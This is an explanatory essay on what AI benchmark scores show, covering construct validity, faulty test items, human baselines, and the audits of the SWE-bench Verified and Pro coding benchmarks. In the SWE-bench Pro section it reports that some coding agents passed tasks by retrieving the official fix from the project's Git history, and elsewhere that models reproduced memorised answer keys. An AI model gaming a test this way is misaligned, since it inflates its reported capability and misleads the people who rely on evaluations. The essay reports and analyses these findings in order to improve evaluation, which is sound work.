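# What AI benchmark scores say about real-world capability: task validity, faulty test items and expert human baselines

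## What a benchmark score claims and how it can mislead

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task or question is called an item. The benchmark's makers supply an answer key for each item, which is either a reference answer or, for programming tasks, a reference solution with software tests. A grader (a string match, the software tests, an AI judge or a person) compares the system's output with the key and marks it as a pass or a fail. The score is usually the percentage of items passed.

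Benchmarks have influenced AI research, funding and law. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus recounts how a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading AI of the day did no better than crude statistical methods. Interest and funding then dried up for years. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had the opposite effect in 2012. Deep learning took off after a neural network beat every rival program at naming what the photographs showed. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the systemic risk they pose.

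### From a pass rate to a capability

Suppose a model passes 80% of the items in a programming benchmark, and a manager concludes that it can do most of what the company's programmers do. For that conclusion to hold, the benchmark's tasks must resemble the company's work. The answer key must be correct, and the grader must pass good solutions and fail bad ones. The test conditions (tools, time, instructions, number of attempts) must be close to those of the job. Since the conclusion is about programmers, someone must also have tested programmers on the same tasks. If any of these requirements isn't met, the 80% may still be an accurate count of the items passed, but it doesn't support the manager's conclusion.

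A benchmark's selection of questions can mislead even when every question is sound. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives the example of two models that look nearly tied on a benchmark of mostly easy questions, although one is much better at the hard questions a user cares about. Easy questions are common. *MMGist* (2026), which presents a benchmark of image understanding, tested 12 models on the 23,250 items of 18 existing tests and found that average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items.

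A grader can fail a correct solution, which is a false negative, or pass an incorrect one, which is a false positive. Coding tests make both errors, and false positives can be common. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that on one well-known set of software repairs, strengthened tests reject 17.7% of the solutions from the median agent that passed the original tests.

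*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of command-line tasks for AI agents, lists the conditions that affect a score on these tasks besides the model and the task itself, including the harness (the software through which the model acts), the budget and the rule for retries. Two laboratories can therefore correctly report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

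### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists. Nobody can observe a personality trait directly, so a personality test needs an argument that its scores reflect the trait. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of it in 1955.

Salaudeen and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI by starting from the claim somebody wants to make. They distinguish a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which one cannot. Their running example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems. One person claims that it can therefore answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a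 human expert. The second claim needs far more support because mathematical reasoning is a construct, whereas textbook accuracy is a criterion that anyone with the textbook can check.

A test has *content validity* if its items cover the subject matter of the claim being made. Salaudeen and colleagues find it reasonable to infer textbook ability from olympiad scores, because olympiad problems often call on undergraduate techniques. This seems generous, since the contest draws on school-level algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and linear algebra is not on the syllabus.

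*Criterion validity* is the extent to which a score goes together with an outcome or a test that people already trust, and it can be checked without arguing about syllabuses. One could give a few dozen systems both the olympiad problems and the textbook questions, and see whether the systems that do well on one also do well on the other. When the outcome is in the future or further downstream, this is called *predictive validity*. An example is whether today's olympiad score predicts how a system will do in next year's algebra course. This kind of check may be enough for a buyer, though a test can pass it even if nobody can say what the test measures.

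No such outcome is available for the claim about expert reasoning, so the evidence has to be indirect. The parts of the test should reflect the parts of the ability. Scores should agree with other measures of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity) and should not simply track something else, such as memory of published solutions (discriminant validity). Salaudeen and colleagues also ask whether a result holds up in other settings and whether acting on it does good or harm.

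Some writers treat construct validity as the whole of validity and the other kinds as evidence for it, while Salaudeen and colleagues list it as one of five kinds. This difference matters little. More importantly, they insist that validity belongs to an inference and only loosely to a test. They quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a model's score of 15 out of 20 on olympiad problems may be poor evidence of expert reasoning but quite good evidence of how the model would do on next year's olympiad.

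A failure of discriminant validity can be hard to spot by reading the items. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that associates strength with men will answer "John", but a model that reads carelessly may do so too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, a difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

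The same study casts doubt on finer distinctions, such as the one between knowledge and reasoning. Models' rankings on knowledge tests correlated with their rankings on reasoning tests about as strongly as rankings within either kind of test correlated with each other. Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, predicted which benchmarks would rank models alike better than a shared subject did. However, they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise a strong model's scores on every test and hide real differences between the tests.

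Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks researchers should build a nomological network before writing test items. A nomological network is a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things one can observe. For reasoning, it would place the ability alongside related abilities such as working memory and above narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence. Without the map, a test may leave out whole parts of the ability. Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human cognitive abilities, and concedes the objection that it is a theory of humans. That theory predicts that tests of different abilities will correlate, but that tests of the same ability will correlate more strongly. Desai and colleagues could not find the stronger correlation for knowledge and reasoning in language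 models.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research literature to find out how often benchmark makers check any of this. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers sorted the remaining papers by hand and kept 445, each with a new benchmark or a substantial revision of an old one. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the conclusions its authors drew.

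Most of the papers (78.2%) define what they measure, though nearly half of these definitions are contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% rely wholly on data that happened to be available, and another 27.0% do so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

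Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare models, yet many reported improvements are smaller than the variation that comes from the choice of test items. On a benchmark of 200 items, a model with a true pass rate of 80% will score between about 74% and 86% in 95% of cases, depending on which items the makers drew.

Of the papers, 53.4% present some evidence of construct validity, 32.4% include a comparison with people, and 31.2% include a comparison with a more realistic setting. The first figure is lenient because it counts papers whose authors merely suggest that their design captures users' intentions better. The review also has weaknesses. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the search misses benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.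 The decimals therefore deserve little trust, but only a very large error would turn 16% into a respectable figure.

### The arithmetic of faulty items

A benchmark with a well-defined subject and a careful sample can still contain faulty items, whose results give little evidence about the capability. Some items are impossible to pass from the information given, for instance because hidden software tests require a function name that is not in the task description. Others are wrongly keyed, so the grader marks a correct answer as a failure. Still others are ambiguous, or have tests so weak that bad work passes.

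*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of faulty questions from popular tests. In one arithmetic problem, you have 14 bags of cookies with 28 cookies in all and must find the number of bags, but the answer key gives 2 instead of 14. Another problem is inconsistent, with ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. A third is about a curve defined by equations that are missing from the question.

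The effect of such items on a score is easy to work out. Let *b* be the share of faulty items, *p* a system's success rate on the sound items, and *g* its pass rate on the faulty ones. Out of *N* items, (1 − *b*)*N* are sound and bring in (1 − *b*)*Np* passes. The remaining *bN* bring in *bNg*. Add the two and divide by *N*, and the score is

*S* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *bg*

A reader wants to know *p*. The leaderboard shows *S*.

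If nothing passes a faulty item, then *g* = 0 and *S* = (1 − *b*)*p*. A flawless system then scores 1 − *b*, which is the ceiling for honest, correct work on the benchmark as graded. With 30% faulty items, the ceiling is 70%. A model that solves 90% of the sound items scores 63%, and one that solves 60% of them scores 42%. Both scores understate how well the models do on sound items, and the gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 21. Faulty items multiply every gap by 1 − *b*, which makes it harder to tell a real difference from luck.

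Near the top, something else happens. Let 10% of the items be faulty, keep *g* at 0, and take a model that solves 95% of the sound items. It scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so it fails 14.5% of the benchmark. Of these 14.5 points, 10 come from faulty items and only 4.5 from the model's own mistakes. About 69% of the failures are the test's fault. In general the share is *b*(1 − *g*)/(1 − *S*), and it climbs as models improve:

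| Success on sound items | Score shown (*b* = 0.1, *g* = 0) | Share of failures due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 18% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

The same 10% of faulty items accounts for a small share of the lost points in the first row and nearly all of them in the last. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer separate them. Readers who assume the ceiling is 100% will miss this, because they will think the model in the last row has 11 points left to gain when it has less than one.

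Real benchmarks show much the same pattern as the table. Vendrow and colleagues re-examined samples from fifteen benchmarks that most researchers considered saturated, and on the majority of them, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' failures. They also caution that the remaining failures are not all noise. After they removed the faulty items, most of the early-2025 models they tested still failed a question about whether a pen or a cup of coffee "got full of ink".

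Makers of new benchmarks often build a harder test by keeping only the items that current models fail, which can raise the share of faulty items without their noticing. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have twice relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The figure rises to 28% among images that one standard classifier misses and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers miss. The share was lower for image-and-text questions in the *MMGist* study, where manual checks found defects in 27.8% of the 695 items that all 12 models failed.

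### When faulty items let systems pass

So far *g* has been zero. Subtracting *p* from both sides of the formula gives the distortion for any value of *g*: *S* − *p* = *b*(*g* − *p*). Faulty items therefore move the score towards *g*. If the software tests are so weak that anything passes, *g* is close to 1 and the score is too high.

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, can raise *g* above zero. A model that has memorised the official solution can reproduce a function name that it could not have guessed from the task, or repeat a mistake in the answer key. Luck can also raise *g*, because a blind guess on a wrongly keyed question with four options matches the keyed answer a quarter of the time. And a model can learn the same systematic errors that the human labellers made. Guo's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happens.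 The single classifier above misses about a quarter of all images, and 28% of the images it misses have wrong labels. By the formula, it must have matched the wrong label on more than a third of the mislabelled images.

Correcting a score from the number of faulty items alone is risky. If a model scores 63% and an audit finds that 30% of the items are faulty, the model could have solved anywhere from 47% to 90% of the sound items. The lower figure assumes that all its answers to the faulty items were marked correct, and the higher figure assumes that none were. Correcting the score requires checking how the model did on the faulty items, or dropping them and recalculating.

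Wrong answer keys can also make the better model score lower than the worse one. Suppose 10% of a test's items are wrongly keyed, and model A solves 90% of the sound items while model B solves 87%. On the wrongly keyed items, A always gives the correct answer and is marked wrong, while B's answer matches the wrong key half of the time. A then scores 81% and B scores 83.3%. In general, B scores higher whenever its lead on the wrongly keyed items, multiplied by their share of the test, exceeds A's lead on the sound items, multiplied by their share.

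In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. Larger image classifiers matched the wrong labels more often than small ones, and did worse on the same images once people had corrected the labels. On ImageNet, a rise of 6% in the prevalence of mislabelled images would have been enough for a small network to overtake a larger one on corrected labels. At the error rates actually found in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, correcting the labels did not change the rankings. Guo found slightly more movement in ImageNet-Hard, a test built from images that models had failed to classify. Of its images drawn from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers, yet correcting the labels moved the top ten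 models by at most two places. This evidence suggests that rankings are fairly robust to label errors, at least when the models are some distance apart. The scores themselves, which people quote when they say what AI can do, are a good deal less robust.

### People as the standard of comparison

People who read that a model scored 85% usually want to know what a person would score. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system, including the instructions, answer format and tools. Such a baseline compares a system with the general population. It is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to trust the system's diagnoses, because most adults have no training in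 diagnosis.

An expert baseline is a human baseline taken from people who work in the field tested. "Expert" covers a wide range of people, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires evaluators to report the number of participants, their fields and their education or experience. The baseline also depends on how the test is set up. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, the organisers recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience and paid each to read up on the problem area for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a higher standard than the average expert's performance, so a model that falls short of it may still be better than most of the participants.

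Many benchmarks report much less about human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on image-and-text benchmarks and found that 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit. Even a careful expert baseline doesn't make the tasks more representative of real work. A system may outscore lawyers on multiple-choice questions, for example, but lawyers seldom answer such questions in their jobs.

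Faulty test items limit human scores as well as model scores. If 10% of the items are impossible or wrongly keyed, experts who never make a mistake will score 90%, and experts who solve 95% of the sound items will score 85.5%. Comparing a model's measured 85% with an assumed human score of 100% is therefore unfair. Testing people on the same items fixes this, but the faulty items can still distort the comparison because *g*, the pass rate on those items, can differ between people and models. Suppose the experts, who have not memorised the answer key, pass none of the faulty items, while a model that solves 93% of the sound items has learned enough of the key in training to pass 30% of the faulty ones. The model scores 86.7% and appears to have overtaken the experts, even though they score two percentage points higher on the sound items.

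## Coding tests with tasks that could not be solved: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix bugs in real software. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released it in 2023, and two later versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, became standard measures of AI coding ability. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI companies featured Verified scores in product launches while their customers used benchmark scores to choose tools. In 2026 OpenAI audited Verified and Pro, found many items that reject correct solutions, and stopped recommending either version.

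### How a GitHub issue becomes a test item

Programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, report a fault or request a feature by opening an issue. Someone with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new software tests. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the change.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 resolved issues and their pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each item, the AI system receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. It does not see the original fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests.

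Two sets of hidden tests then grade the edit (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the edit resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the edit has broken anything else. The system passes the item only if every test in both sets passes.

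But a programmer wrote the FAIL_TO_PASS tests to check one particular fix, knowing its details. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test checks for a warning with an exact wording, including the numbers of the version that declared the setting obsolete and the version that would remove support for it. A programmer who simply made the setting work would fail. The maintainers chose the wording in a discussion that the AI system cannot see.

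### Screening 1,699 items down to 500

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers in 2024 to find faulty items. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen items from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an issue that was too vague, and FAIL_TO_PASS tests that would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 counted as severe. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so one severe rating was enough to remove an item.

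The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the items for these and other faults, which left about 540. It kept as many as it could of those that would take an engineer more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and published the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. If the removed items had all been impossible, passing 33.2% of the rest would have given it only about 10.5% on the original. The actual 16% implies that GPT-4o passed roughly 8% of the removed items. OpenAI accepted the loss of some passable items and said its filter was probably overzealous.

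Most of the 500 items are small jobs. After reading the items, the developers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. These times were not measured. OpenAI gave no human baseline, saying only that it expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the items.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of the 138 items that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported.

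They found material faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49 items (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the issue never mentioned. The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI chose items that a strong model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, it is striking that so many faults survived the 2024 screening, in which an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to remove an item.

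An item from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has a test that is too narrow. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes programmers can add about the kind of data a variable holds. For a variable `a` hinted as text, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

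An engineer can add this feature in many ways, for instance by putting a few lines in the code that draws the diagrams. The gold patch adds a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. The hidden test file begins by importing that function, so if it doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. A solution without the function therefore counts as a failure even if it produces exactly the diagram the user asked for.

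The example of tests that are too wide comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` takes numbers *a*, *n* and *p* and is meant to find every *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder after division by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses a root when *a* is a multiple of *p*. With *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both *a* and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0, so 0 is a root, but the function doesn't return it.

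An engineer who reads this adds a check for the missing case, and the function then returns 0. However, the pull request behind the item resolved three issues with `nthroot_mod`, and the item includes the text of only one. The pull request's description also lists support for composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime), which is not requested in that issue. The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the included issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

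Other benchmarks have items like these too. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 programming milestones in one benchmark had a test that required a name or file path that was not stated and could not be inferred. The parts of the code that depended on such a name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that did not. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the models but shifted scores within individual projects. Ding also checked four other benchmarks. The problem affected at least a third of tasks where the descriptions were release notes or AI-written summaries, and almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

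### An implied ceiling of 83.6%

The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If no honest solution can pass them, the highest possible honest score is 83.6%, or 418 items. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower. If the top model passed none of the 82, then about 86% of its failures were on faulty items and it had solved about 97% of the sound ones, which would mean SWE-bench Verified was saturated.

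The true ceiling could be higher or lower. OpenAI's reviewers described the 82 items as extremely difficult *or* impossible, and a model may be able to pass some of them with a good guess. OpenAI concedes, for example, that a model might think of writing a function like `get_annotation`. But the reviewers did not examine the 362 items that o3 solved consistently. Some of these could also be faulty, because their tests may be too weak or o3 may have remembered a detail that nobody could have worked out. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own test results on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The page mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of items are faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

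Scores soon went past 83.6%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026. One commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had thought the benchmark saturated well below 100% and had not been sure such a score was possible. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 of the 500 items, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even if Fable 5 solved all 418 items that OpenAI had not listed as faulty, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered nearly or completely impossible.

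### Contamination as a way past impossible items

OpenAI had already seen a smaller version of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 passed 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one item, from the website-building toolkit Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. An engineer working on the issue before the fix existed could not have known that name. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter that might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2. Django's public release notes describe the parameter, and the model had evidently learned about it in training.

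Such passes make the ceiling less informative. If the model's 80.9% score included passes on 31 of the 82 faulty items, it would have solved about 89% of the sound items, not 97%.

OpenAI next tested how much models from three companies remembered of the test items. It gave GPT-5 each item's description, gold patch and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much item-specific information the three models revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's ID, reproduced the exact change in the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code verbatim. GPT-5.2 recalled the right file, function and condition from a fragment of one sentence.

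These examples prove that the models had seen some of the items in training. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, because a model that remembers a fix may have been able to write one anyway. Anthropic addressed that question in the technical report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to a page of notes titled *SWE-bench*, it had Claude estimate the probability that each solution was memorised. Word-for-word copying and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while overlap that any competent programmer would produce did not count. Anthropic concluded that contamination does not explain the model's improvement over earlier ones. That may be right, since a stronger model is also better at guessing what a hidden test will require. But if the earlier models had seen the same items, the improvement is weaker evidence about the absolute score.

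OpenAI published its developers' ratings in 2024 but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish the item-by-item results of its 2026 audits. Outsiders therefore can't settle the matter by dropping the 82 items and recalculating the scores.

### SWE-bench Pro and its longer instructions

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that companies report scores on SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Scale AI, which provides evaluation services to AI developers, had released the benchmark in September 2025. It has 1,865 items from 41 projects. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe how the team tried to avoid contamination and unfair tests.

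To limit contamination, the team took 731 public items and 858 unpublished ones from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The team hoped this requirement would discourage AI companies from training on the projects. Another 276 items came from the private code of start-ups. OpenAI's probes found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. But the licences did not keep the items out of training data altogether. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it acknowledged in a footnote to the model's SWE-bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization."

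To prevent unfair failures, people added two parts to the rewritten issue text. A list of requirements describes behaviour that the tests check, and an interface section lists any classes and functions that the tests expect. One item asks for Google Books to be added as a back-up source of book information for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements specify the function to write (`stage_from_google_books`), the file to put it in and the exact form of a web address. A similar section for the pylint item would have included `get_annotation`.

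Deng and colleagues tested how much the additions matter. GPT-5 passed 25.9% of the public items with them and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to hidden tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. That probably explains much of it, but the requirements also specify where the code should go and what it should do in awkward cases, which an engineer would otherwise have to decide. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. A score on SWE-bench Pro therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed plan more than how well it would turn a user's complaint into one.

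### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public items. An automated filter flagged 286 items as suspicious based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these items in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each item from the description, tests and gold patch before looking at the automated analysis.

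The agents and the researcher found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the 731, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Neither review covered the 445 items that the filter did not flag, so the counts leave out any faults in those items.

The faults were of four main kinds:

- Some tests are too strict and insist on details of the original code.
- Some descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an engineer could not reasonably infer.
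- Some tests check so little that incomplete work passes.
- Some descriptions are misleading and point towards behaviour that the tests reject.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading task description from the Open Library project. The instructions specify one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

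OpenAI attributes the faults to how both benchmarks were built. Programmers wrote the issues, fixes and tests for one another, often over long discussions, and did not intend them as self-contained problems. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

### How a model scored 80.3% with 30% of the items broken

The best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise came from the test conditions. In the paper by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 25.9% in runs with a cost limit of $2 and 41.8% in the main results. Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% seems to contradict the audit, because no model could score above 70% if 30% of the items were impossible.

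But models can still pass many of the faulty items. Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 items. The agents flagged 200 items as broken and left 531 unflagged, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. The engineers flagged 249 and left 482 unflagged, so by their count it must have passed at least 105 broken items.

Weak tests account for some of these passes, because they let almost any reasonable attempt through. The agents' review flagged 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 items) for weak tests, and the engineers flagged 9.4% (about 69 items). Even if Fable 5 passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 items that were too strict, underspecified or misleading by the agents' count, or at least 36 by the engineers'. These minimums assume that the model passed every item that was not flagged as faulty.

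A model can sometimes guess what a strict test requires from the naming conventions in the surrounding code, or it may remember the original fix from training. On SWE-bench Pro, a model could more easily look up the fix. The copy of each project that the AI systems worked in contained the full history from Git, the software programmers use to record every change to a project, and that history included the later fix.

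Datacurve, a start-up that makes data and tests for AI systems, reviewed runs by ten model configurations and found that some had retrieved the official fix, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in more than 12% of their reviewed runs. Retrieved fixes accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models retrieved the fix in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The review came before the release of Fable 5, so it is unknown how much of that model's 80.3% came from retrieved fixes. The loophole is easy to close. Epoch AI, for example, deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

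### Two other checks of SWE-bench Pro

Within a day of OpenAI's February recommendation, an independent critic published an audit of 100 randomly chosen items from SWE-bench Pro, made with help from Claude, and concluded that the benchmark was much worse than the one it was replacing. The most common problem was weak tests. For example, one task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another item, from the project flipt, has a wrong answer key. It involves an operator meant to check that a value is *not* in a list, and the first version did the opposite. The programmers later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the original tests. Those tests require the answer "false" for whether 3 is absent from a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct solution fails.

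Datacurve counted runs that were graded wrongly, not faulty items. It drew 30 items at random, ran each of the ten configurations three times on every item, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat adds the two figures to get an error rate of about a third of all runs, which suggests that both are percentages of all the runs reviewed. If so, and if the judge was right, the true success rate on these items was about 15 points higher than the score.

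The two checks measured different things, so their findings on whether the tests are mainly too weak or too strict do not necessarily conflict. A weak test causes an error only when a model submits a wrong solution, so a benchmark can have many weakly tested items and still produce more false negatives than false positives. Datacurve's figures need some caution because the company published them while launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and nobody checked the AI judge's verdict on each run. However, OpenAI's audit also found faults in the tests, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate them because it had recommended SWE-bench Pro.

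### The coding tests now in use

In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had been copying fixes from the project history. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and moved ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, although neither model had changed.

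DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no official fix was online for models to learn. Epoch AI describes its graders as hand-written programs that check what the code does, regardless of how it is structured. By Datacurve's own count, using the same AI judge, the graders wrongly accept 0.3% of solutions and wrongly reject 1.1%. The instructions are about half as long as those of SWE-bench Pro, but the reference solutions add more than five times as much code. At launch, scores ranged from 70% for GPT-5.5 to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro.

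Datacurve acknowledges that DeepSWE has no tasks in Java or C++ and few that involve locating a bug or reorganising existing code. It also acknowledges that every model has to edit files through typed commands, although companies train their models on special editing tools. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, discusses a reference solution that fails its own test. It also reports no trace of one task's solution in the project's public code and discussions, which supports the claim of originality for that one task out of 113.

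Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, went further in rewriting material from GitHub. For its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, drawn from projects they maintain. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the code works and whether it is good enough to merge. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle errors in the original. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the original solution. A merged pull request can therefore be an unreliable answer key. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% in October 2026.

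FrontierCode also penalises solutions that leave out some things the instructions don't mention. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a solution should fix both. Cognition argues that a good engineer would infer this. That is reasonable, but the sympy item had a similar problem, because its tests also covered more than the issue described. The difference is whether a careful engineer could have worked out the extra requirement from the code, and reviewers can disagree about that.

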